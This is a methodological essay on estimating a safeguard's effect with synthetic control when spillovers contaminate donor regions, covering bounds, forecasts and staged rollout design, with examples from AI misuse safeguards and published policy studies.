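Physical distance is a poor default for modelling how a safeguard's effect spreads in an AI system. Suppose the safeguard in A displaces 4 incidents to D, a distant region that shares A's language, and the analyst uses the distance pattern with factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for B, C and D. The regions record 30, 40, 40 and 44 incidents. Ordinary synthetic control gives −10.8, close to the true −10. The distance pattern gives −13.2 and implies that the safeguard prevented 4.2 incidents in B, where it had no effect. The specification test might detect this error, since $\kappa_{\mathbf{A}}$ is 2.7, but only if the model fits ordinary months much better than that.

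Cao and Dowd's estimator doesn't require distance. The analyst can replace $e^{-d_j}$ with any of the measures that can rank donors by risk, such as the share of A's accounts that were also active in region $j$. A single measure would force VPN use and the spread of jailbreaks to follow the same pattern. With two, the spillover on region $j$ becomes

$$s_{jt} = b_{1t}\,v_j + b_{2t}\,l_j,$$

where $v_j$ measures exposure through VPNs and $l_j$ exposure through shared language. The two coefficients can have opposite signs, so the model allows for VPN users raising incidents in B while B's users see fewer examples of misuse to copy. Each extra channel adds an unknown, however, and four regions can't support many.

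*Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) describes a related framework in which the analyst predicts exposure from outside data and uses a spike-and-slab prior to shrink the estimated spillovers rather than the donor weights. This could suit a company with many possible measures and little idea which ones matter.

Because the outcome is a rate, the company should divide traffic from A by the number of users in the receiving region, using figures from before it announced the safeguard.

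A map of exposure shows which regions a safeguard elsewhere could affect, whereas a map of similarity shows which regions tend to have similar outcomes. *Graph-regularized synthetic control for spatial panels with post-only treated locations* (2026) uses a map of similarity to give related treated places similar donor weights, and assumes that the donors are unaffected. Shared language could be used to draw either map. Regions that share a language may have similar incident rates because they respond to the same events, even if a safeguard in one never affects the others. Past correlation between their incident rates therefore can't establish that a safeguard in one will affect another.

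Even the right map is of little use if a workaround reaches every region within days, because their exposures will then be nearly equal.

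## Setting bounds when any donor may be affected

If a workaround may have reached any region, the analyst cannot name any donor as unaffected or reliably map how the effect spread. They can still work out the range of direct effects that fit the data under assumptions they are willing to defend. Economists call this range the identified set. It is often wide, and *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) points out that such wide bounds reflect a lack of information, not a failure of estimation.

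### Limits on the size or direction of spillovers

Suppose ordinary synthetic control gives −12 and the fit is exact. Rearranging the contamination formula gives

$$\tau = -12 + \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

The last term is a weighted average of the donors' spillover effects. If the analyst is confident that no donor gained or lost more than 4 incidents, this average lies between −4 and +4, and the direct effect lies between −16 and −8.

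The analyst can also ask how large the limit must be before the sign of the effect is in doubt. With a limit of $M$ incidents, the range runs from −12 − $M$ to −12 + $M$, so it includes zero once $M$ reaches 12. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) calls this a breakdown value. The direct effect would be zero if all three donors had gained 12 incidents each, or if only B were affected and had gained 24, because its weight is 0.5. B recorded 44 incidents in the displacement case, so a gain of 24 would mean it would have had only 20 without the safeguard. The company can check whether B has ever been that low.

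Limiting the direction of spillovers can be more useful than limiting their size. Suppose the safeguard can only displace harm, and the donors together can't gain more incidents than A loses. The fall in A is then at most 12, which occurs if no harm is displaced. It is at least 8 because no donor has a weight above 0.5, so displaced incidents can raise synthetic A by at most half of A's fall. A fall of 8 and a rise of 4 together make up the gap of 12. The direct effect is therefore between −12 and −8.

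The total effect is much less certain. It could be −12 if no incidents moved, or zero if all 8 moved to B. A company that cares about total harm learns only that the safeguard didn't increase it, which the company had assumed at the start.

The assumption can also be wrong. One published jailbreak could cause more incidents in other regions than the safeguard prevents in A.

### Using every mixture of donors

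These bounds use a single comparison between A and synthetic A. Wei narrows them by using every possible mixture of donors, since the same direct effect and spillovers must fit each mixture.

Suppose for now that each donor is a valid comparison on its own. In the displacement case, comparing A with B then gives $\tau - s_B = -14$, and comparing A with C or D gives −10. If every spillover is between −4 and +4, the comparison with B allows direct effects from −18 to −10, and the others allow −14 to −6. Only effects from −14 to −10 fit all three comparisons, so the range is half as wide as before.

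Real donors don't match that well, so Wei gives each mixture an allowance based on its own record. Let $G_t(w)$ be the difference between A's change in period $t$ and the average change of the donors under weights $w$. Let $G^0(w)$ be the difference that would have appeared after the start date if no region had the safeguard. With $n$ earlier changes, the assumption is

$$|G^0(w)| \le L \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} |G_t(w)| \quad \text{for every set of weights } w.$$

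When $L$ is 1, the missing gap can be as large as that mixture's average past gap, and when $L$ is 2, twice as large. Mixtures that tracked A closely get a smaller allowance than those that tracked it poorly, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one synthetic control. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* traces this way of bounding an assumption's failure to Manski and Pepper (2018) and Rambachan and Roth (2023). One of Rambachan and Roth's rules limits how far trends can depart from parallel after treatment, based on how far they departed before it.

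For example, suppose minor jailbreaks in earlier months moved the four regions in the same proportions as the large one did, but only about a tenth as much. A's monthly change then differed on average by 0.7 incidents from B's, 0.3 from C's and 1.3 from D's. It exactly matched the change in the mixture of 50% B, 30% C and 20% D. The table gives the possible direct effects in the displacement case, where the true effect is −10.

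| Comparisons used | Spillovers between −4 and +4 | Harm only displaced, and no more than A's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic A only, exact fit | −16 to −8 | −12 to −8 |
| Every mixture, $L$ = 0 | −14 to −10 | −10 to −8.5 |
| Every mixture, $L$ = 1 | −14.3 to −9.3 | −10.3 to −8.3 |
| Every mixture, $L$ = 2 | −14.6 to −8.6 | −10.6 to −8.2 |

Wei proves that the conditions for all of the infinitely many mixtures reduce to a finite list of linear inequalities. For any proposed direct effect, a computer can then check whether some combination of spillovers and counterfactual outcomes satisfies these inequalities.

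### Choosing the allowance

The analyst can't learn from the data how large $L$ needs to be, because $G^0(w)$ involves outcomes that nobody observed. Wei suggests using earlier periods as a guide to its scale. The analyst takes each earlier period in turn, pretends the policy had just started, and finds the smallest $L$ that would have covered every mixture's gap in that period. In the four-region example, a month with movements twice the usual size would need an $L$ of 2. These figures help the analyst judge which values are cautious, but they don't estimate or cap the $L$ needed after the real start date.

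For example, if the large jailbreak arrives in the first month of the safeguard, the gaps between A and the individual donors are ten times their usual size, and $L$ would have to be 10. An analyst who had calibrated $L$ on quieter months might choose 2. The analyst would notice the mistake in this case, because with $L$ at 2 no direct effect is compatible with either set of restrictions in the table, which means that at least one assumption is wrong. With $L$ at 10 and spillovers between −4 and +4, the range is −14 to −10, which again contains the true effect.

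This works because the mixture of all three donors still matches A during the jailbreak. Wei's rule gives no allowance to a mixture that matched perfectly in the past, whatever the value of $L$. That is risky if the match was luck, or if a new factor appears. Wei describes a version that adds a fixed margin to every allowance, but doesn't use it in the published results.

### Limiting the common shift

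Even using every mixture of donors does not determine the common shift, so the identified set has no upper or lower bound until the analyst adds restrictions from outside the comparison.

Some plausible restrictions don't help with this. Knowing that B's spillover is larger than D's gives no information about the level of either. Others bound the effect on one side only. If harm can only be displaced, then with $L$ at zero the direct effect can't be below −10, because a larger fall would require C and D to have lost incidents. But it could be any higher number that doesn't make A's counterfactual negative. Adding the assumption that the donors gained no more than A lost brings the upper bound down to −8.5.

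Wei's main outside restriction is a spillover budget, a cap on the total size of all the spillovers, counting gains and losses alike:

$$\sum_j q_j |s_j| \le \rho \, y_1(0).$$

Here $q_j$ is donor $j$'s population relative to the treated unit's, $y_1(0)$ is the treated unit's counterfactual outcome, and the analyst chooses $\rho$. The budget doesn't require the analyst to know which donors were affected or in which direction.

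In the four-region example, a budget with $\rho$ at 1 allows total spillovers of up to the number of incidents A would have had without the safeguard. With $L$ at zero, the direct effect lies between −32 and −1. The lower end is so low because a larger assumed fall in A implies a larger counterfactual, which permits larger spillovers. With $\rho$ at 2, the range includes zero. A budget is more informative when the donors have many more people than the treated unit, because even a small shift in every donor's rate then uses up the budget.

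### The Arizona employment law

Wei applied the method to the Legal Arizona Workers Act, which from January 2008 required employers to check new hires through E-Verify, a federal system for confirming that someone is allowed to work in the United States. In 2014 Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael used synthetic control to estimate that the law reduced the share of Arizona's residents who were Hispanic noncitizens by 1.50 percentage points. They used this share because household surveys don't record legal status. The one-sided placebo p-value was 0.021.

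The law could have affected other states if migrants left Arizona for them or settled there instead of in Arizona. If so, the donors' shares would have risen, and the estimated fall in Arizona's share would be too large. Migrants might also have left the country or never come to it, so the analyst can't assume that Arizona's loss equals the other states' gain.

Wei used survey data for Arizona and 46 donors (45 states and the District of Columbia), leaving out four states with similar laws. The earlier record consists of eight annual changes from 1998 to 2006, and the outcome is the change from 2006 to the average of 2008 and 2009. Under the main budget, the spillovers can total up to twice the number of Hispanic noncitizens Arizona would have had without the law.

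Calibration on the eight earlier changes gave maximum values for $L$ of 2.3, 2.7 and 1.5 for underlying models with one, two and three factors, respectively. Wei therefore reported results for $L$ from 1 to 3. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, that a 5 percent test did not reject under the main budget.

| $L$ | Lowest effect not rejected | Highest effect not rejected |
|---|---|---|
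| 1 | −4.19 | +0.17 |
| 2 | −4.66 | +0.64 |
| 3 | −5.13 | +1.05 |

Every range includes both zero and the published −1.50, even when the budget is halved or doubled. The law may have reduced the share by more than Bohn and colleagues estimated, or it may have had no effect. The method doesn't assign probabilities to the values inside a range, so the fact that most of each range is below zero doesn't make a fall more likely.

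Survey error seems to widen the ranges more than uncertainty about spillovers does. Raising the budget from $\rho$ = 1 to $\rho$ = 4 widened the range at $L$ = 2 only from 5.03 to 5.83 points. In a simulation with the same amount of survey error, the identified set was 2.3 points wide, but the ranges from the test had a median width of 5.9 points. A company that counts incidents from complete logs would avoid that error, though it could still miss incidents that nobody reports or detects.

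### When mixtures help

Wei used the same simulation to test the gain from using mixtures as well as individual donors. Wei started from the Arizona data and kept the total size of each donor's earlier mismatch, but rearranged the pattern in two ways. In the first design, all the mismatches had the same sign, so averaging donors couldn't cancel them. In the second, Wei chose the signs so that averaging would cancel them almost completely.

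With individual donors alone, the identified set ran from −3.37 to −1.07 points in both designs. Adding every mixture left the set unchanged in the first design but narrowed it to between −2.13 and −1.81 points in the second, reducing its width by 86 percent.

That figure is close to a best case, since Wei built the second design to produce cancellation. It also leaves out survey error. With the actual amount of error, the median range was 33 percent narrower in the second design than in the first (3.9 points wide compared with 5.9). The tests were conservative, wrongly rejecting the endpoints of the identified set in at most 2.6 percent of runs, below the acceptable 5 percent. But they also had low power. At the actual level of error, they rejected a value one point outside the set in only 10 to 20 percent of runs.

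### Forecasting without donors

Another way to deal with the common shift is to stop comparing regions. Celli and colleagues contrast control-based methods, which estimate the counterfactual from untreated units, with forecast-based methods, which predict it from each unit's own past. The estimated effect is then the recorded outcome minus the forecast.

In the displacement case, a forecast of 40 for every region gives the correct effects (−10 for A, +4 for B and zero for C and D) and doesn't require a list of affected donors. Forecasts can also detect a spillover that all the donors share.

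Celli and colleagues show what each approach can estimate as a single number, and the next table summarises their results. They allow for several treated units, which may also affect one another.

| Which units spillovers reach | Control-based methods | Forecast-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Some, and the analyst knows which | Effects on treated and untreated units, and the average over all units | The same, except that they can't separate a unit's own treatment from spillovers it receives |
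| Some, but the analyst doesn't know which | None of these | The effect on treated units and the average over all units |
| All, and the analyst knows how exposed each is | Only the effect of a unit's own treatment at a given exposure | Effects on treated and untreated units, and the average over all units |
| All, with exposure unknown | None of these | Average effects on treated units, on untreated units and on all units |

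"None of these" doesn't mean that comparisons are useless. Wei's bounds apply in exactly those cases, but they give a range.

Forecasts rely on the no-anticipation assumption and two others. The process that drove past outcomes must continue unchanged apart from the policy, and past data must contain enough information to predict later outcomes well.

Forecasts therefore fail if anything else changes at the same time. In the month when the jailbreak arrives, they give a direct effect of +3, the same as a before-and-after comparison. They give a total effect of +37 instead of −6, because the regions have 43, 64, 50 and 40 incidents and the forecast for each is 40. A new AI model released that month could cause a similar error. Synthetic control still gives −12, because the jailbreak affects the donors too.

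*Forecasted Treatment Effects* (Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner, 2023) states the same limit for policies that apply to everyone at once. The method fits a simple time trend to each unit's own history, extends it past the start date, and averages the resulting effects. The individual forecasts can be inaccurate as long as their errors average out, so a few earlier periods may be enough. But an unforeseeable shock that hits all units doesn't average out. A company that treats only region A also has just one forecast, so it can't average out the error.

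Botosaru and colleagues offer two remedies for a common shock. The first is a control group that experiences the shock but not the treatment. This would be a clean donor, which the analyst lacks here. The second is another outcome that the shock affects and the treatment doesn't. A company with a safeguard against fraud might use another kind of incident that the same jailbreak makes possible, provided the people blocked by the safeguard don't switch to it.

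They also recommend a placebo check, where the analyst pretends the policy started earlier and checks whether the forecasts imply an effect. This can expose a poor forecasting model, but it can't rule out a shock that coincides with the policy.

### How the two approaches compare in practice

Celli and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data for 3,109 American counties, 200 of them treated. The policy affected treated counties and spilled over to their neighbours. The true average effect over all counties was 0.77. The data covered five periods before the policy and one after it.

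| Method, for the average over all counties | Average error | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, correct map of spillovers | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Difference-in-differences, map that misses most affected counties | −0.41 | 0.01 |
| Machine-learning forecast | +0.03 | 0.55 |
| Linear trend for each county | +0.06 | 0.63 |

Forecasts were nearly right on average and didn't depend on the map, but any single forecast-based estimate could be far off. This is because the simulation included random shocks common to all counties, which forecasts couldn't predict and averaging over thousands of counties couldn't remove. Difference-in-differences with the bad map had a lower root-mean-square error (0.41) than the machine-learning forecast (0.55). Forecasts avoid contaminated donors, but whether they are the better choice depends on whether spillovers or common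 shocks are larger.

Their study of car theft in Buenos Aires shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. After the 1994 attack, police guarded 37 of the 876 blocks in the data. The table gives the estimated change in monthly thefts per block in August, the first full month of protection. Difference-in-differences assumes that blocks more than two away from a guarded block were unaffected.

| Blocks | Number | Difference-in-differences | Forecast |
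|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
| One block away | 161 | −0.085 | −0.035 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.023 | +0.064 |
| More than two blocks away | 452 | 0 (assumed) | +0.041 |
| All | 876 | −0.011 | +0.029 |

Celli and colleagues interpret the forecasts as evidence that protection displaced thefts to more distant blocks, adding more there than it prevented nearby. If they are right, it isn't safe to assume that displaced harm can't exceed the local reduction. The increase elsewhere could be larger if police left other streets to guard the buildings.

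But displacement alone is unlikely to explain these estimates. Multiplying them by the number of blocks gives about 7 fewer thefts in and next to the protected blocks and 33 more elsewhere. A general rise in car theft that August would produce the same pattern. Subtracting 0.041 from every forecast-based estimate leaves −0.076 for blocks one away and +0.023 for blocks two away, close to the difference-in-differences figures, so the two methods' estimates for those blocks differ mainly by a common shift.

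The data begin in April 1994, so the forecasts can't account for a rise that happens every August. The placebo check for early July found no significant effect on average, but it couldn't detect a change that began in August. The overall estimate of +0.029 has a standard error of only 0.009, but this reflects differences between blocks and leaves out the risk of a citywide shock.

Even an inexact forecast can also supply the outside restriction that Wei's method needs. Suppose D's history suggests that it would have had between 37 and 43 incidents without the safeguard. It recorded 40, so its spillover was between −3 and +3. In the displacement case with $L$ at zero, that alone puts the direct effect between −13 and −7. The best region to use is the one whose incidents are easiest to predict, even if it matches A poorly. D barely reacts to jailbreaks, so a margin of 3 incidents might be defensible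 for D, though it would be far too narrow for B.

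## Planning a staged rollout so that its effect can be estimated

A company that hasn't yet introduced its safeguard can prevent some of these problems instead of correcting for them afterwards. It can start in regions that have good comparisons, leave other regions without the safeguard to serve as donors, and collect the necessary data from early on. But in the four-region example, each month that a region goes without the safeguard means 10 more incidents per 100,000 users.

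### Which regions go first

Picking the first region by lottery works badly when there are few units, as Abadie and Zhao (2021) explain in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*. A lottery gives the right answer on average over all possible draws, but the company gets only one draw. If it draws B, no mix of the other regions can match B in a month with a jailbreak. Randomising users within a region creates a different problem. Abadie and Zhao's example is a ride-sharing company that pays some of a city's drivers more. Those drivers work longer hours and take customers from the others, which biases the comparison.

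Their alternative is to choose the treated regions and the donors together, using data from before the start. Treated regions get weights $c_j$ and donors get weights $w_j$. Each set is non-negative and sums to one, and no region can be in both. The simplest version minimises

$$\Big\lVert \bar{X} - \sum_j c_j X_j \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \bar{X} - \sum_j w_j X_j \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $X_j$ holds region $j$'s past outcomes and other characteristics, and $\bar{X}$ is their average over the whole market. A small first term means that the treated regions resemble the market, so their results are a better guide to a wider rollout. A small second term means that the donors resemble it too.

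Suppose minor jailbreaks in the past moved regions A, B, C and D in the proportions 13, 20, 10 and 0, which average 10.75. If the company can treat only one region, under this rule it treats C, because 10 is closest to the average and a weighted mix of the other three can match 10.75 exactly. If it can treat two, it could treat A and C and keep B and D as donors, or treat A and D and keep B and C. In either split, the treated pair and the donor pair can each be weighted to match the average exactly.

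In *Synthetic Design*, Doudchenko, Khosravi and colleagues (2021) also choose treated units and weights together, but they look for treated units whose past outcomes the donors can match closely. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, so they use mixed-integer programming, a standard method for optimising over yes-or-no choices. The resulting estimate should be reliable for the chosen regions but may not apply elsewhere. B would be a poor candidate because it is hard to match, but it reacts most to jailbreaks and may need the safeguard most. Abadie and Zhao offer a version in which the analyst sets how much matching the two groups closely counts relative to making them resemble the whole market.

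### Treating linked regions together

Abadie and Zhao's design doesn't account for spillovers between regions. If the safeguard displaces users from A to B, the company may want to treat both regions together so that users can't avoid the safeguard by moving to B. But of the ways to split the four regions into two pairs, this is the only one in which the pairs can't be matched. The treated pair's sensitivity lies between 13 and 20, and that of C and D between 0 and 10, so the estimate is off by at least 3 incidents in a month with the large jailbreak.

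Splitting A from B biases the estimate every month. Suppose the company treats A and C, the safeguard prevents 10 incidents in each, and 4 of A's incidents move to B. The donor mix that matched the average is 54% B and 46% D, so the mix rises to about 42 and the estimate is −12 instead of −10. Which split is better depends on how often large jailbreaks occur. A company with twenty regions may not have to choose, because it can require linked regions to start together and then look for the best match among the remaining splits.

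The advice to "use clusters" can mean two opposite things. Abadie and Zhao group regions with similar characteristics, such as American cities with similar weather, then treat some regions in each group and keep the others as donors. This makes the comparison closer, but similar regions may also share users and forums. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) instead groups units that affect one another, so that they tend to receive the treatment together. For a safeguard whose effects spill over into other regions, the second kind of cluster is usually safer. The company can form these clusters by measuring the share of accounts active in both regions of each pair, and should do so before the announcement changes where people are active.

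Treating a cluster together also loses information. If A and B always have the same treatment, the company can estimate the safeguard's effect on the pair but not how much A's safeguard affects B.

### Regions to hold back, and for how long

The most useful regions to hold back are similar to the treated ones but have few links to them. Celli and colleagues describe how Garin and Rothbaum (2025) chose comparison regions this way in a study of American counties where large government-financed plants were built. Their clean controls were counties of similar population, outside the major manufacturing centres and not adjacent to a county with a plant.

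The company should hold back several such regions. D may be the least exposed region in the example, but D alone can't match A during a jailbreak. The held-back group needs to match the treated regions without donors that will soon get the safeguard.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the effect and the leaks appear. Two weeks may be enough to detect VPN use but not a workaround that spreads slowly between forums. If regions C and D have 100,000 users each, withholding the safeguard from them for six months means allowing 120 incidents it would have prevented. A company could reasonably decide that a more precise estimate isn't worth that many serious harms, especially if it already has good evidence that the safeguard works.

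### How much earlier data to collect

A longer pre-treatment record makes it harder to match the treated region by accident. Abadie and Zhao suggest reserving the last part of that record as "blank periods", which the analyst doesn't use to fit the weights. Any gap between the treated region and its synthetic control in those periods shows how far the two diverge without treatment.

Their significance test compares the average size of the gap after the start with its average size in other sets of periods. With five blank periods and five treated ones, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. With three of each, the lowest p-value is 1/20, just enough for a test at the 5 percent level, and with two of each it is 1/6. The test assumes that the blank and treated periods would be interchangeable without the safeguard, and a new jailbreak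 can make that assumption false. The usual placebo test, which reassigns the treatment among regions, isn't an appropriate alternative here because the company chose the treated regions for how well they match.

I would want more than a year of monthly data, plus the blank months, because misuse may follow school terms and holidays. The company should count incidents the same way in every region throughout that period. If the safeguard comes with a better detector that runs only in A, recorded incidents there could rise while actual harm falls.

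A region with no data from before the safeguard is a bad place to start the rollout. *Graph-regularized synthetic control for spatial panels with post-only treated locations* explains that every set of donor weights then fits equally well, because there is no past to match. In simulations, borrowing weights from related treated places only sometimes worked better than matching on other characteristics, so it is better to collect the earlier data if there is still time.

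### Recording where users live

For each incident, the company should store both the user's apparent location and a home region assigned before the announcement. When 8 incidents appear to move to B only because users in A connect through a VPN server there, the records will show home region A and apparent region B, so the company can count this leak directly instead of inferring it from B's total.

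The company also has to decide whether a user's apparent location or home region switches the safeguard on. If it uses apparent location, people in A can avoid the safeguard by using a VPN to appear to be in B. Using home region prevents this, which is closer to what would happen once every region has the safeguard. New accounts have no history from which to infer a home region, so the company can assign them by billing country or phone number where it has these, and report them separately.

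### What later stages add

A second stage, in which B also gets the safeguard, can show what the people who moved from A to B do then, which the first stage can't. The table gives the incidents in each region under three possibilities.

| What displaced users do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Stay and use a jailbreak | 34 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| Move on to C | 30 | 30 | 48 | 40 |

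Whether they give up or move on to C, the result in A and B is the same, so the company can learn which happened only if it keeps watching C. The held-back regions also help separate the effect of the second stage from other changes that month.

With many units, a randomised rollout can provide evidence about the effect even when the links between units are unknown. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) treats random groups in successive stages, uses the measurements from each stage to estimate how the average outcome changes as the treated share grows, and extends that curve to everyone being treated. Four regions are far too few for this, but a company might be able to do it with thousands of schools or workplaces. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering* adds that knowing the links can still improve the estimate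 by helping to choose which units to treat together.

### When a donor gets the safeguard

Each later stage of the rollout leaves fewer untreated regions to serve as donors. Suppose C introduces its safeguard in month 4 and this affects no other region. For the first three months, synthetic A can be 50% B, 30% C and 20% D. From month 4, C can no longer be included, and the best match becomes 65% B and 35% D. If 4 displaced incidents remain in B throughout, the estimate for A changes from −12 to −12.6, even though the effect in A has not changed.

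Using only B and D from the beginning would avoid the jump but leave C's information unused for three months. Fitting new weights each time a donor leaves uses all the information but can create changes that look like changes in the effect. *Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Eslami, 2026) describes this trade-off and proposes a compromise that passes the departing donor's weight to the remaining donors, favouring those with a similar past, and then penalises new weights for differing from that result. In a pilot with 80 simulated datasets, a moderate penalty gave smaller errors than either no penalty or a very strong one. Eslami presents this as an early result and hasn't proved that it holds generally.

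A donor can also become unusable before its start date. If users in C learn in month 3 that they are next, some may leave early. If this removes 5 incidents in C, which has a weight of 0.3, synthetic A falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the safeguard looks less effective in A. Users in C could equally rush to misuse the system before the safeguard starts, which would make it look more effective in A. C should therefore leave the donor pool when the company announces C's start date, and announcing each stage separately will keep donors usable for longer.

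### What to register in advance

Registering a plan means depositing a dated copy that the company can't later alter. It can keep the copy private until the rollout ends, so that the plan itself doesn't warn users in the regions still waiting. The plan should include:

- the order and start dates, and what would justify changing them, since moving a region forward because its incidents are rising would bias the comparison;
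- the main outcome and the rule for assigning home regions;
- the donors for each stage, when each one leaves, and how the analyst will choose new weights;
- any weeks to exclude because of tests, announcements or new models;
- the expected leaks, and what in the data would reveal them.

The last item is easy to neglect, but a company that decides only afterwards which change in B counts as a leak can explain away almost any result.

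### Change.org's writing tool

The petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect.

Their main analysis is difference-in-differences with Australia as the control. It compares 65 weeks before any testing with the eleven weeks of unequal access, using 279,131 petitions. They excluded the 26 weeks in between, when the site ran A/B tests in the countries that later got the tool, because they didn't know which users had it. A company studying its own rollout would know this and might be able to use those weeks. The gap also makes the parallel-trends assumption more demanding, since it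 has to hold for up to 37 weeks after the last week before testing.

Access to the tool lengthened the median petition, previously 110 words, by about 54 words (95 percent interval 47 to 60). Petitions also became harder to read and more similar to one another. The share that received a comment within 30 days didn't improve (a change of −2.5 percentage points, interval −6.4 to +1.3), and neither did the share that reached ten signatures. These are effects of having access, whether or not people used the tool. More than half of the petitions written with access appeared to be AI-generated, based on a classifier trained to recognise the tool's writing.

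Corpus and colleagues registered this analysis in advance and disclosed what they had added to it, such as the measure of similarity. They also ran a well-chosen placebo check, treating October 2022 as the launch date and leaving the same 26-week gap before it. The check found no significant effects, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. It can't rule out something peculiar to Australia in late 2023, such as the national referendum that October. The design's main weakness is that it has only one control country.

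As a further check, they built synthetic controls from Australia, New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late. The results agreed with the main analysis. But New Zealand and India had failed the test for similar earlier trends. Australia appears in both analyses, so the second is independent of the first only to the extent that the synthetic controls give weight to New Zealand and India. A placebo test with three donors couldn't have given a p-value below 1/4.

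### Could the tool have affected Australia?

People everywhere could already use ChatGPT to write petitions. Corpus and colleagues assume that this use was similar in Australia and the other countries, and they detected similar levels before the tool's release. The assumption must also hold through the eleven weeks. If some Americans switched from ChatGPT to the new tool, that is part of the tool's effect, but it is a spillover if Australians turned to ChatGPT after hearing about AI-written petitions.

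Australians may have reached the tool through a VPN, copied the style of American petitions or turned to ChatGPT. These are the most likely spillovers, and each would have made Australian petitions longer, so the estimate of 54 words would be too low. The tool could have had no effect only if spillovers made Australian petitions 54 words shorter, which is hard to imagine.

The result for comments is less certain. If AI-written petitions made readers distrust the whole site, Australian petitions would also have drawn fewer comments, and the comparison would understate the harm. If supporters instead turned from AI-written petitions to Australian ones, the comparison would overstate it. Corpus and colleagues think that most readers arrive through friends, social media or the news, so direct competition for readers is probably weak. At face value, the estimate implies that the tool could have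 raised the share of petitions with a comment by 2 points only if spillovers had raised Australia's share by 4.5 points.

A comparison without Australia supports the finding on length. Among people in the treated countries who wrote more than one petition, those who gained access between their first and second petitions made the second about 39 percent longer. The increase was 6 percent for those who had access for neither petition. The same data don't show that access harmed outcomes, since the odds of a comment fell by 25 percent for those who gained access and by 34 percent for those who had it for both petitions.

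Corpus and colleagues ended their analysis on 15 December because Australia, a donor, got the tool later that month. When they extended the analysis to 31 December, the weekly effects on the text were no longer significant in the last two weeks, probably because Australians had started using the tool too.

### AI-use targets at a Chinese company

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a rollout that became staggered by accident. A medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. In July 2025 headquarters halved the target in a memo, but some branches waited for a formal notice. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December.

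Gong and colleagues compared 42 branches by difference-in-differences and found that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 percent. About 90 percent of the reduction was in queries that were repeated or unrelated to work. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent.

The branches hadn't switched at random, but their earlier AI use and other characteristics didn't predict when they switched. News of the change could still have reached the waiting branches. If employees there had eased off early, the comparison would have understated the reduction. Gong and colleagues could check for this because many employees under the old target stopped at almost exactly 200 queries. In the waiting branches, they kept doing so until their own branch switched.

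This is stronger evidence than a general statement that the branches were far apart, but it can't show that nobody relaxed early or whether one branch's sales affected another's. If salespeople in different branches compete for the same hospitals, one branch's gain could be another's loss, and the 7 percent would overstate the gain to the company. The sales data also cover only eight branches. For a safeguard, a similar mark might be a particular jailbreak that makes sense only where the safeguard is running. If it appeared in B, that would suggest that people or methods had arrived from A.

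### The extra effect of a treated neighbour

Once several regions have the safeguard, A's result may include help or harm from its neighbours' safeguards. Krajewski and Hudgens (2025), in *Accounting for spillover when using the augmented synthetic control method*, use two groups of donors to separate this spillover from the effect of A's own safeguard. They assume that only neighbours affect one another, and that the spillover depends only on whether at least one neighbour is treated.

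Suppose A and its neighbour B both have the safeguard, and A records 26 incidents. The analyst builds one synthetic A from untreated regions that border a treated region but do not border A. This estimates how many incidents A would have had without its own safeguard but with a treated neighbour. If the estimate is 37, the estimated effect of A's own safeguard is 26 − 37 = −11 incidents. The analyst builds a second synthetic A from untreated regions with no treated neighbours, which estimates A's incidents if neither A nor its neighbours had the safeguard. If that estimate is 40, the combined effect is 26 − 40 = −14 incidents, and the additional effect of having a treated neighbour is −14 − (−11) = −3.

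Krajewski and Hudgens applied this to the first COVID-19 lockdowns in Chile, which began in seven municipalities in late March 2020. The outcome was the average number of people each case infected. In Lo Barnechea, a largely residential area, they estimated that the municipality's own lockdown cut this number by 30 to 40 percent over the first week, and that its own and its neighbours' lockdowns together cut it by 33 to 60 percent. In Santiago, the commercial centre, they estimated that the municipality's own lockdown had almost no effect, but that the combined cut was 32 to 55 percent. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that Santiago benefited mainly from its neighbours' lockdowns.

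All the confidence intervals for these two places include zero, which was almost certain to happen because the earlier period was only one week. With seven earlier days and one later day, the formula Krajewski and Hudgens give can't produce a p-value below 1/8, so a 95 percent interval couldn't have excluded zero however large the effect was. A company that wants to measure neighbour effects therefore needs a much longer record, as well as enough donors of both kinds. It could create the first kind by deliberately leaving some regions next to treated ones without the safeguard.

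### When the pattern of treated neighbours matters

Having one treated neighbour may differ from having three, and it may matter which neighbour it is. Agarwal, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Network Synthetic Interventions*, extend synthetic control to this general case. They write region $i$'s outcome as a sum of contributions from itself and each of its neighbours:

$$y_{it} = \mu_{ii} \cdot \lambda_t(a_i) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mu_{ij} \cdot \lambda_t(a_j) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

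Here $a_j$ indicates whether region $j$ has the safeguard, $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours, $\lambda_t$ contains shared factors that depend on that treatment, and $\mu_{ij}$ is how sensitive region $i$ is to these factors through region $j$.

To estimate what region A would have recorded under a different rollout, the analyst looks for donor regions with the same number of neighbours as A. In the earlier period, each donor and its neighbours must have had the same pattern of treatment as A and its neighbours. In the later period, they must have had the pattern that the different rollout would have given A and its neighbours. The estimate is a weighted combination of the donors' outcomes, and the weights can be negative.

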